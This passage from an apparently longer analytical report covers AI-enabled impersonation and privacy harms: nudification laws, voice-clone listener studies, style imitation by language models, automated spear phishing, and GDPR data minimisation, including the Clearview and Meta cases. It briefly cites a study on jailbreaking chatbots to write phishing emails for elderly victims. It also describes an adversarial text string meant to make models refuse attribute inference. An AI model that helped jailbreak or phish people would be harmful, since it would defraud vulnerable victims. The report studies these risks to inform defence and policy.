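The removal duty starts only when someone finds the image and reports it. Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that after she reported the pictures, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. The search for copies also covers only identical ones, and a user can make a new version in seconds. In the Wyoming case, one photo allegedly led to thousands of different images.

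Data from January provide a rough baseline for judging whether the duty works. Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, reported that on 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexual images of children in the Center's sample were still public in posts on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that some images remained available at their direct web addresses after the posts were gone. A fair test would repeat the check on images people have reported since May.

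The European Union has also banned the tools. An amendment to its AI Act that took effect in July 2026 added "nudification" apps and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material to the Act's short list of prohibited practices. The ban began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Act's prohibitions bind companies that put an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and those who use one professionally. Fines for violations can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

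An app whose only purpose is to undress people in photos is an obvious target for regulators. Grok is harder to regulate because undressing people is one of many things it can do, so a regulator would have to judge its safeguards instead of its advertising. This matters because the largest known wave of these images came from a general-purpose tool. Marsh, of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes far beyond Grok, and that X blocked the group's research into it.

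The ban is only days old, so any effect is not yet visible. Google's and OpenAI's chatbots had become stricter before the ban. In tests that NPR reported in July, both refused a simple request to put a woman in swimwear, which they would have carried out in 2025. Public anger is a more likely cause of this change than a ban that was still months away.

Neither law does much about an adult who makes such an image of another adult at home and keeps it private. The Take It Down Act applies only if the image is published, and the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A separate EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalize sharing manipulated sexual images without consent, but it doesn't cover images that are never shared. One argument for leaving this gap is that a law against private images would have to regulate what people keep on their own computers,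 and the woman pictured may never learn that the image exists. But she would probably object if she did, and the image could easily be shared later.

Downloadable models leave a larger gap in regulation. The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover prohibited ones, so releasing an undressing app for free in the EU is still illegal. But a general image model is not an undressing app, and no regulator can recall the copies that people already have. Developers can act before release, as Stability AI did in 2022 when it filtered sexual material out of the training data for the second version of Stable Diffusion. Users complained, and researchers later found that this version was much less popular than the versions before and after it, and that a more recent version produced a higher proportion of sexual content. The filter seems to have worked, but users could choose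 another version.

Sites that host modified models are another point of control. In May 2025, more than a year before the European ban, one large site banned content that depicts real people. 404 Media called the decision a major blow to the trade in nonconsensual AI pornography.

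## Imitating a person from voice clips and writing samples

Voice cloning can make a person appear to say things they never said, using only a short recording. The recording supplies what distinguishes their voice, and a model trained on many other speakers supplies the rest, much as an image editor can start from one photo of a face and fill in what's missing from pictures of strangers. Writing is harder to imitate from a small sample, but a written scam often doesn't require imitating anyone's style.

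### How a voice clone works

Many voice-cloning systems use two neural networks. The first converts a recording into a fixed-length list of numbers that describes the speaker's voice. Developers train it on recordings of many people until clips of the same person produce similar lists and clips of different people produce different ones, regardless of what is said. The second, a speech generator, learns from recordings and their transcripts to read text aloud in the voice that a list describes. To clone a new voice, the system computes its list once from a clip, and the generator can then read any text in that voice.

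The list is short, with between 192 and 512 numbers in the six speaker models that *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) compares. That is enough because the list only has to capture how one voice differs from others. The hypothetical nurse's fundraiser video doesn't show how she sounds when she is sobbing after a car crash, so if a fraudster wants sobbing, the generator has to supply it from what it learned about other people.

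In January 2023, Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a research model that needed only a three-second recording to imitate a voice. It skips the summary and continues the clip as if it were the start of a longer recording. Cheap commercial services soon offered something similar. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) made each clone from a speaker's answers to two short prompts, using a service that costs as little as $5 a month. Tang and Groh made each clone from one recording, averaging 11.6 seconds. The nurse's forty-second video is longer than what either study used for a clone.

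### Can listeners tell?

Barrington and colleagues tested separately whether a voice clone sounds like the right person and whether it sounds human. In the identity test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether one person had spoken both. Nobody told them that some voices were artificial. In the other test, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. The table lists their results alongside those from Tang and Groh and from *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025).

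| Study | Listeners | Judgement | Clone | Real recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 304 | Same person as in a real clip | 83% (median) | 100% (median) |
| Tang and Groh | 1,290 | Same person as in a real clip | 59% | 69% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Human | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test | 50 | Human | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second test | 50 | Human | 70% | 72% |

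The identity test is closer to a fraudulent phone call, because a caller doesn't warn anyone that the voice may be fake. When Barrington and colleagues played listeners two different people with similar voices, the median listener said "same person" only 11% of the time, so the listeners weren't simply giving that answer to every pair.

Tang and Groh's lower figures don't mean that clones have become less convincing. Their real recordings came from interviews and podcasts with 100 public figures, and people sound different from one interview to the next. Listeners recognised two real recordings as the same person only 69% of the time, so that is the fair standard for clones, which fell ten points short of it. The clones also varied widely. For about a quarter of them, most listeners thought they were hearing somebody else. The researchers did not raise acceptance by replacing poor clones,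 as a fraudster could.

Lavan and colleagues found almost no difference between clones and real voices, but their method made a difference hard to detect. Their clones drew on about four minutes of speech, much more than in the other studies. The researchers also removed breaths and background noise from every clip and chose human recordings without obvious mistakes, so the real voices lost some of the irregularities that make them sound human. Listeners' judgements of real voices also depended on what other voices they heard. They were correct 62% of the time when the alternatives were clones, but 81% of the time for the same recordings when the alternatives were generic AI voices, which copy nobody in particular and were easier to spot.

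The worst result comes from a small study of scam scripts. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people the openings of fake calls from banks, tax offices and lotteries. Half the clips were generic AI voices and half were human actors reading the same words. Accuracy was 37.5%, while guessing would give about 50%. Bhatti and colleagues conclude that the listeners could not tell the voices apart, but a score this far below chance suggests that they noticed differences and interpreted them backwards. They took pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a human speaker, and the researchers had written "uh" and "um" into every script. With only two actors and two AI voices, the result may depend on how those four happened to sound.

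Brief training doesn't seem to help people recognize artificial voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), listeners' brain responses to real and artificial voices differed after training, but their answers got no better. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that unaided listening is unreliable under realistic conditions. It also cites a 2022 finding that older people were easier to fool, but Barrington and colleagues found no significant effect of the listener's age in either of their tests. The common belief that only the elderly fall for calls that use artificial voices therefore has weak support.

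All these listeners judged the voices of strangers or public figures. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener could not name the speaker. A father knows his daughter's voice far better, and Tang and Groh cite earlier work in which familiarity helped listeners match recordings of the same person, so he may catch a clone that a stranger would accept. But he would hear it over a phone line, while frightened, and without a real recording to compare it with. These experiments do not show which effect is stronger.

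### Documented calls

The best-established case is an imitation of Joe Biden's voice, one of very few incidents with both a surviving recording and an identified maker. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in his voice telling them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. Investigators traced the call to a political consultant and to the man who had made the audio for $150. According to Barrington and colleagues, the consultant was fined $6 million and the phone company that transmitted the calls $1 million. A jury later acquitted the consultant of New Hampshire's criminal charges.

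Most of what the public knows about the AI impersonation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio comes from a State Department cable of 3 July 2025. According to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal in mid-June, with a display name that looked like Rubio's official email address. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. Bloomberg's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025) quotes the cable's judgement that the impostor "likely aimed to manipulate targeted individuals". The department warned all its embassies and consulates, according to the Associated Press account in Fortune (2025). One official told the Associated Press that the attempts had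 failed and were not very sophisticated.

Rubio's case is weak evidence of how exposed an ordinary person is, since anyone can find hours of a secretary of state's speeches. The voice was also only one part of the deception, because the account name and text messages had to persuade the recipients too, and neither required cloning.

Family-emergency calls are the form of this fraud that ordinary people fear most, but the evidence that they use cloned voices is weaker. In the best-known case, Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee in June 2023 that she had received a call that January in which she heard her 15-year-old daughter sobbing. A man then demanded a ransom, starting at $1 million. The daughter was safe on a ski trip, and DeStefano paid nothing. Her testimony is strong evidence that the call took place and that the voice convinced her, but much weaker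 evidence that the voice was cloned, because a frightened parent may also mistake a stranger's crying for her child's. Fraudsters were posing as grandchildren in trouble long before voice cloning existed.

### What the loss figures count

In April 2026 the FBI published its first annual count of losses to AI-related fraud (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, with $893 million in losses. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that older adults accounted for $352 million of this.

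Very little of that money went to callers with cloned voices.

| Type of fraud | Reported losses with an AI link, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Investment scams | $632 million |
| Business email compromise (fake payment orders) | $30 million |
| Romance and confidence scams | $19 million |
| "Distress" scams, such as family-emergency calls | Just over $5 million |
| All AI-related complaints | $893 million |

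Distress scams make up about 0.6% of the total. The share from cloned voices may be smaller, because it's unclear from the FBI's wording whether the $5 million covers only calls with AI or every distress scam that victims reported. Other rows also include fake videos and voices of celebrities in investment scams and cloned voices in payment orders, but the FBI doesn't separate these from chatbot-written messages.

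The total counts complaints that mention AI, which doesn't establish that AI was used. The FBI cautiously refers to a "likely AI-nexus" for romance scams and a "reported AI-nexus" for investment scams. The breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, so almost 8,900 complaints and $95 million in the total fall under none of the listed crimes.

A victim who says a voice was AI-generated may well be wrong. In Barrington and colleagues' test, listeners called a clone artificial 60.8% of the time, but also called a real voice artificial 32.6% of the time. If victims judged calls equally well, the reliability of their reports would depend on how common clones are.

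| Calls that really use a clone | "AI voice" reports that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 17% |
| 1 in 4 | 38% |
| 1 in 2 | 65% |

For example, if one call in ten uses a clone, listeners will correctly report AI in about 61 of 1,000 calls and mistakenly report it in about 293. The same effect weakens an attack on pseudonymous accounts when few of the targets can be found. Unlike test listeners, many real victims probably decide that the voice was artificial only afterwards, when a relative or a news story suggests it. Few people record such calls, so an expert usually has no recording to examine.

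Reported losses may also be too low, because people who never suspect a clone won't report one, and many fraud victims don't complain to the FBI at all. The FBI notes that investment scams cost over $8 billion in total, and takes the gap between this and the $632 million as proof that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. But the gap would be the same if most investment scams involved no AI. The available figures show that cloned-voice calls to families happen and that victims attribute a few million dollars in losses to them each year, but nobody knows the true amount.

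### Imitating how someone writes

The simpler way to make a language model imitate a writer is to paste a few of the person's texts into its input and ask for another in the same style. The model picks up patterns from the examples, but its parameters don't change. The other way is *fine-tuning*, which continues the model's training on the person's texts and so changes its parameters. Fine-tuning takes more text and effort, but it works much better.

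In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could imitate 400 ordinary writers. They gave each model five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked it to write that text in the person's style. A program trained to recognise authorship then compared the result with the person's own writing. The researchers also ran the test without samples. The table shows how often the program accepted texts by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the real author's.

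| Kind of text | Without samples | With five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 94% | 97% |
| Emails | 86% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 53% | 66% |
| Blog posts | 10% | 21% |

The high scores for news and email come mostly from matching the subject, not from imitating the writer. The model scored 94% on news without seeing any of the journalist's writing, because the summary told it what to write about and the program weighs subject as well as style. The samples added between 3 and 13 points. Giving the models up to ten samples instead of two made little difference, and a commercial detector still classed most of the imitations as AI-written. The forum row is the relevant one for the nurse's gardening comments, and it suggests that a handful of them would let a forger imitate her writing only roughly.

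*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) found that newer models did no better in a stricter test. From 2,144 Amazon reviewers, the researchers chose the 100 whose style varied least. They gave six models three reviews by each person and asked for a review of a different kind of product. Software that measures similarity of style decided whether the new review was close enough to pass as the same person's. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, and the five other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded between 0% and 2.5% of the time.

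Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the simple prompt, 743 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the sample reviews. When the researchers compared two sets of reviews by the same person, for each of 100 people, they found only 58 exact matches in total, though they made half as many comparisons. Gemini still copied 690 sentences when the prompt firmly told it not to. Copied sentences could help a forgery fool a relative or a colleague because the person really wrote them, but anyone who searches for them online may find the originals.

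The low rates probably overstate the risk to most people in one respect, because Gupta and Ishihara tested only the writers with the most consistent styles and found that consistency made writers easier to imitate. But the rates probably also understate the risk, because the two tested only methods that need little skill, reasoning that wrongdoers prefer low-effort ones. Their more detailed prompt added guidance on style but still just asked the model to work from the sample reviews. They cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which more elaborate attacks succeeded in up to 78% of impersonation attempts. Both experiments on everyday writers also used software to judge the imitations, and people may be easier to fool than software built to compare authors.

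For published authors, fine-tuning reversed the result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with degrees in creative writing and three AI models to imitate 50 prize-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. The authors included Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, 28 readers with creative writing degrees strongly preferred the human imitations. The 516 general readers saw no significant difference in how faithful the two were to the author's style.

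The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The trained readers then had a 74% chance of choosing the AI passage as the more faithful imitation, and the general readers had an 80% chance. A detector that had caught 97% of the earlier AI passages flagged only 3% of the new ones. The median cost was $81 per author.

Readers compared the model with other people imitating Atwood, so these figures do not show that it matched Atwood herself. The studies of everyday writers used a harder test, in which software compared the model with the real author. The amount of text also differed, since a novelist's complete works are far longer than three reviews. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no link between the size of an author's output and the quality of the imitation, but even their least productive author had written whole books. The models' original training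 data probably also included writing about these famous authors, and often the authors' own work.

None of these studies fine-tuned a model on one ordinary person's posts. Wang, Tripto and colleagues avoided it because most people provide too little text. The nurse may be an exception. If she wrote 100 words a day for eleven years, her comments would total about 400,000 words, the length of several novels. At the prices Chakrabarty and colleagues report, fine-tuning a model on them would cost too little to deter an imitator.

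### Messages built from public facts

A message can exploit public information about its recipient without imitating anyone. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested this on 101 volunteers. An AI tool searched the web for each target, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it. The researchers counted how many volunteers clicked the link.

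| Emails | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary phishing emails (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written entirely by the AI tool | 54% |
| Written by the AI tool with human help | 56% |

The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the targets and wrong for 4%. With only about 25 people in an average group, the small differences among the last three rows are not meaningful, but the gap between them and the control group is too large to be due to chance. It is unclear how much of the effect came from the personal facts, because the control emails also differed in content and style. The time each email takes matters more than the click rate, since a human expert can write only a few such emails in a day, while the tool could write them for thousands of people.

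In a 2025 follow-up by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, 11% of 108 older volunteers fell for at least one chatbot-written email. That is close to the control rate in the 2024 experiment, but the people and the emails were different, so comparing the two cannot show whether age or tailoring explains the result. The preference test by Chen and colleagues, in which volunteers mostly chose messages based on their own profiles, suggests that tailoring does. Clicking on a message or preferring it does not cause a loss unless the person also hands over money or a password.

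Speech and language models can also be combined to hold live phone calls, as in ViKing, an experimental system that connects a language model and a synthetic voice to a phone line. In controlled tests, it persuaded many participants to reveal sensitive information. Such a system often doesn't need a cloned voice, because it can pose as a stranger, such as a bank employee.

### Chatbots that play a real person

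A persona chatbot turns facts about a person into a character that answers in the first person. On Character.AI, a service where users create such characters, someone made one of Jennifer Ann Crecente, who was 18 when her former boyfriend murdered her in 2006. The Washington Post reported that her father, Drew Crecente, found it in October 2024 through an automatic alert for her name. The page showed her name and yearbook photo and described her as an expert on video games and journalism. Her uncle is a video game journalist, so the description may have confused her with him. The company removed the chatbot after the family complained publicly.

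Jennifer Crecente's father had kept her name and photo online because he runs a charity in her memory that works to prevent teen dating violence. In terms of contextual integrity, he had shared them so that people would remember her and learn from her death, but the chatbot used them to entertain strangers. Probably nobody who talked to the chatbot believed it was her, but as with the Grok images, the harm didn't depend on deceiving anyone.

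Persona chatbots need less material than any other imitation, because a name, a photo and two lines of description are enough and the model makes up the rest. The result may sound nothing like the person, but if the person has died or has never written much in public, few users could tell.

### Who is harmed

The person a model imitates is often not the person who is deceived. If a fraudster calls the nurse's father in her voice, he loses the money, and she may never learn that a video she posted made the call possible. Her father could not have protected himself by posting less, because the sample was hers. The Rubio messages similarly put at risk both Rubio, whose authority the impostor borrowed, and the officials who might have revealed something to the impostor.

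Imitating a voice takes a much smaller sample than imitating writing because of the role voice plays in conversation. On the phone, people treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, so an imitation has to be good, and seconds of audio are now enough to convince many listeners. In a text message or email, readers identify the sender mostly by name and address, as with the impostor's account name in Rubio's case, and a short message contains too little style to check. The father would probably trust a text from his daughter's number even if it sounded nothing like her, so the weakness of style imitation offers little protection against fraud.

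Close imitation of writing matters more when the text is long or when someone examines it later. Gupta and Ishihara mention the British murders of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, in which the killers sent text messages in the victims' style to mislead the police. Forensic linguists study such messages for small habits of spelling and phrasing, and a model that reproduced those habits would make their work harder. A person could also lose a job or a friendship over a convincing forged post or letter, and she would have to prove that she didn't write it.

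Imitation can also harm professional authors without deceiving anyone. In a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, readers preferred AI-written passages in an author's style that cost a tiny fraction of a writer's fee. A publisher could label a book written this way as AI-generated, and it might still take sales from the author whose works trained the model.

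## Data minimisation: does collecting and posting less help?

Every harm described so far began with material that somebody had posted or collected, so an obvious response is to post and collect less. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, makes this a legal duty for organisations through two rules in Article 5. *Purpose limitation* means that an organisation must collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and may not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. *Data minimisation* means that it may collect only the data those purposes require. A gardening forum, for instance, needs an email address to run an account but not a date of birth.

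As a defence against recombination, the rule relies on four claims:

- A model can combine only material that it can obtain.
- The less it obtains about a person, the less harm the result can do.
- The people who collect or post the data can tell which items are unnecessary or risky.
- The law binds the people who collect and combine the data, and they obey it.

A model can combine only the data it can obtain. There is good evidence that less material means less harm in deanonymisation. An attack on Reddit users identified people with ten films in common about fifteen times as often as people with one. Two legal cases concern whether companies obey the law, and several experiments test whether individuals can tell which of their posts are risky.

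### Clearview: a database that kept growing

Clearview AI, an American company, built a search engine for faces from photos on the public web. According to the Upper Tribunal's summary of a UK ruling on the company, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the software crawls the web for pictures of faces, stores each one with related data, and converts the face into numbers so that similar faces get similar numbers. A client uploads a photo and receives the closest matches with their stored data. The system is not a generative model, but it could supply one with a starting point, as the face-search engine did in I-XRAY.

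A database like Clearview's is close to the opposite of minimisation. Police who want to identify one robbery suspect need pictures of that suspect, but Clearview collects everyone's pictures in advance in case a client needs them. The hypothetical nurse's holiday photo could be among them.

In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French regulators fined Clearview €20 million each. They rejected its argument that its business interest justified the collection, partly because people who put photos online could not have expected this use. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, for a total of about €96 million. The regulators had little need for the minimisation rule because they found that Clearview had no legal basis for collecting the photos at all. The European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch Supervisory Authority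 imposes a fine on Clearview* lists the GDPR articles behind the Dutch decision, which cover matters such as lawfulness, sensitive data and people's access to their own data. Article 5, which contains the minimisation rule, is not among them.

The fines seem to have had little effect on Clearview's collection of images. The company held over 10 billion images at the time of the 2022 decisions, and by October 2025 it said it had collected more than 60 billion, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024) reports that the company's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process" and unenforceable. EU authorities have so far found no way to enforce their fines and bans against the company,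 according to the Austrian privacy group noyb. noyb therefore filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where a conviction could send Clearview's executives to prison, particularly if they travel to Europe.

Clearview appealed only in the UK, according to noyb. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, had fined it £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal set the fine aside in 2023 because the company's clients were foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal disagreed, holding that a private company does not escape UK data protection law by serving foreign governments. It also broadly interpreted "behavioural monitoring", the activity that brings a foreign company within the law's reach. Under this interpretation, collecting, sorting and storing data automatically can be enough, without a human watching anyone, if somebody, even a different organisation,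 may later use the data to profile a person.

This reading could matter beyond face search, because it would also cover a foreign company that compiles files on people in the UK for others to query. It is not yet settled, because Clearview received permission to appeal in December 2025 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The Court of Appeal held a three-day hearing in October 2026. The parties dispute whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign states exempts it (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). Clearview denies that it monitors behaviour and says that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026). No judgment had been reported by early December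 2026. If Clearview loses, a lower tribunal must still decide whether the fine was justified.

American courts have not resolved the matter either. In July 2026, a federal appeals panel threw out the settlement of a class action over Clearview's use of biometric data (Bilyk, 2026, *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*).

### Meta: a purpose that needs nearly everything

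Clearview ignored the EU's regulators, so its case shows little about how much minimisation achieves when a company tries to comply. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a better test. In April 2025 it announced that it would train its AI models on the public posts and comments of adult users in the EU. A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale of North Rhine-Westphalia, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training before it began. The court refused on 23 May 2025. Its reasoning was provisional because this was an urgent application, not a full trial.

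Meta relied on *legitimate interest*, a legal ground in the GDPR for using personal data without consent. The use must be necessary for that interest, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The court accepted that training requires very large amounts of data, which Meta could not reliably anonymise in full, and that no less intrusive method would work as well. It also gave weight to Meta's safeguards. The company had removed identifiers such as names and email addresses, and users could object or make their posts private.

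The decision points to a weakness in minimisation. The rule limits an organisation to the data its purpose requires, but the organisation chooses that purpose. A forum needs very little data to run user accounts, while a company training a general AI model can plausibly argue that it needs almost everything it can find.

The Cologne court also considered the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to get consent before combining a person's data from different services. It found that Meta was not combining data in this sense, because it did not link a user's Facebook posts with the same user's Instagram posts. That is a reasonable description of training, but recombination usually happens later, when someone asks a model about a particular person. Stopping Meta's training would therefore not have prevented anyone from running an agent on the nurse's comments.

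In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the Cologne court's main conclusion into the GDPR. Developing and operating an AI system could then count as a legitimate interest, provided that the developer minimises data when selecting sources and training, protects any personal data that remain in the model, and gives people an unconditional right to object. The change would need approval from the European Parliament and from member states' governments in the Council. It is separate from the AI Act amendment that took effect in July 2026. It would probably make companies' legal position more certain without changing it much, because the court had already reached a similar result under the existing text.

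### Three gaps in the rules

The GDPR does not apply to individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity". This exemption is meant for activities such as keeping an address book or writing letters, but a stranger investigating the nurse may try to rely on it. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted it narrowly. In 2003 the court held that the exemption did not protect a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a public web page, and in 2014 that it did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. A stranger who publishes the nurse's address would therefore have to comply with the GDPR. The law is less clear if he keeps a file on her to himself, and a regulator would probably never learn of the file. The company whose model he uses cannot rely on the exemption, because the GDPR still applies to whoever provides the tools for a personal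 activity.

California's privacy law has a larger gap. Businesses must limit their collection and use of personal information to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate, but the law doesn't count "publicly available" information as personal. That includes government records and anything a business reasonably believes the person made available to the general public. Virginia and other states have similar exclusions. Lawmakers excluded this information because limits on using public records could violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a public post is still personal data, and a company needs a legal basis to use it.

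The Californian exclusion does not cover biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge, so a face database like Clearview's could not rely on it. In 2022 California's attorney general also concluded that a business's inference about a consumer is personal information even if it is based on public facts. The nurse could then ask a company for its guess about where she lives, but she could not use the law to stop it collecting the forum comments behind the guess. The law also binds only businesses, not private individuals.

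The third gap would remain even if every organisation obeyed a perfect minimisation law, because one clear photo or a few seconds of audio is enough to make a fake. If the nurse deleted 99 of her 100 photos, the risk of a fake sexual image would be nearly the same. To remove that risk, she would have to take down every photo of herself and persuade the hospital and her friends to do the same. This is one reason lawmakers have turned to banning the images and the apps that make them.

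### Can people tell which posts to change?

Data minimisation should work better against inference harm, because that harm depends more on the amount of material. People can delete or rewrite posts that reveal too much, but they first have to recognise them.

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether 240 adults in the United States could tell what a language model might infer from short comments. Each person read four comments by invented users and rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes, such as age, occupation or location. Only one attribute was inferable from each comment. Participants spotted it 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%, well below chance). About 14% of participants missed all four inferable attributes, close to the 13% (0.6⁴) expected from guessing.

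The researchers then told the participants which attribute the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer that attribute. The rewrites succeeded 28% of the time. ChatGPT, with the same information and a simple prompt, succeeded 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool that finds and removes personal details, succeeded with 24% of comments when it replaced the details with placeholders and 12% when it made them more general. These figures overstate the tool's success because they leave out the 22% of comments in which it found nothing to remove.

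Outside an experiment, nobody tells the writer which attribute to hide. If people notice 48% of risks and can fix 28%, they would protect themselves in about 13% of cases, assuming the two skills are independent. The comments were invented and participants had no personal stake in them, so people might take more care with their own posts.

The commonest way of rewriting was also the least effective, as a sample of 124 rewrites shows. Some rewrites used more than one strategy.

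| Strategy | Rewrites that used it | Share of those that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing or replacing words | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting details | 33% | 63% |
| Making details more general | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

The researchers tried to include as many successes as failures, so the right-hand column overstates how often each strategy works in general. The last four rows are too close to rank, since only about 14 rewrites added ambiguity. But paraphrasing clearly did worst, because it usually changed the wording and left the clue. One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace", but a model could still identify the city. A participant changed the palace to a local ghost story spot, the monarch to a man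 and the ornate halls to halls, and this worked.

Software could help by pointing out which posts matter. *GraphProfiler* infers attributes from a person's posts and cites the posts it relied on. Across 208 real Reddit histories, it typically cited about 3% of a person's posts for each inference. To check whether the cited posts mattered, the researchers took 30 users whose attributes the system had inferred correctly, removed those posts and ran the system again. They compared this with removing the same number of random posts, and repeated the test on invented histories.

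| Posts removed | Inferences still correct, real histories | Inferences still correct, invented histories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random posts | 88.3% | 80.9% |
| Cited posts | 73.3% | 66.4% |

In the real histories, the score dropped by about 27 points when the cited posts were removed and by about 12 when posts were removed at random. Some of the drop in both cases probably has nothing to do with the missing posts, because the test began only with correct answers, some of them perhaps lucky, and the system rebuilds its picture of the user on every run. The difference of about 15 points is therefore a better estimate of what the cited posts contributed than the full 27.

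Nearly three-quarters of the inferences about real users survived. The share could not have fallen close to zero, because the system covered only age and sex in the real histories, and a guess about sex is right about half the time whatever the posts contain. Long histories also repeat clues. A model could infer the right answer from the cited posts alone 52% of the time, but it could usually find other clues without them. The researchers suggest repeating the cycle of checking and rewriting. For the nurse, that would mean editing eleven years of comments several times and trusting a profiling tool with all of them.

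Automated rewriting does most of this work for the user. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model tries to infer an attribute and explains its reasoning, and another rewrites the passages used in that reasoning. On invented profiles, this cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.6% to 33.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 67.5% to 34.7%. Rewriting works better for some attributes than for others. In a test on Llama 2, a smaller model, accuracy fell from 74% to 7% for location but only from 51% to 41% for income. There are only a few broad income levels to choose from, so even vague clues give a model a fair chance of being right.

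Their abstract gives a more striking figure, a drop from around 50% to below 5%, but it applies only to open-weight models. It comes from combining rewriting with a second technique, adding a string of text to the end of a post that is meant to make a model refuse to infer anything. Finding the string required access to a model's internal probabilities, so the researchers could not tune it against closed models such as GPT-4o. An attacker who noticed the odd text could delete it, leaving only the protection from rewriting.

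Rewriting works best before posting. Archives, search engines and scrapers may already have copied an old comment, and deleting or changing the original does not alter the copies. Like editing photos, rewriting also makes posts less useful to others. A post about "a local ghost story spot" that doesn't name Munich is of little use to someone planning a trip there.

### Regulating collection or regulating use

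Some privacy scholars think the law should focus less on what data an organisation has and more on how it uses them. Solove argued this in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024). He mainly criticised the extra protection that the GDPR and many other laws give to "sensitive" categories of data, such as health and religion. Algorithms can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones, so a list of everything that might reveal a sensitive fact would cover almost all personal data, while a narrower list would miss much of the danger. Solove concluded that protection should be proportionate to the harm and risk created by each use of data.

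The argument for regulating how data is used fits inference harm well. The commuter's complaint about a hook turn belongs to no sensitive category, and a moderator would have had no reason to delete it. A rule about use would restrict the stranger who runs the nurse's comments through a model to find her. Minimisation would instead put the burden on the forum, which might have to delete years of advice about clay soil that other gardeners still read.

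A strict rule against collecting public data would also lose some benefits. Conger and colleagues could count Grok's sexual images only because a firm collects posts from X in bulk. Investigators who verify footage of an attack need other people's photos of the same street. The GDPR makes some room for such work by allowing organisations to reuse data for research, statistics and archives under safeguards, and it requires member states to reconcile data protection with journalism.

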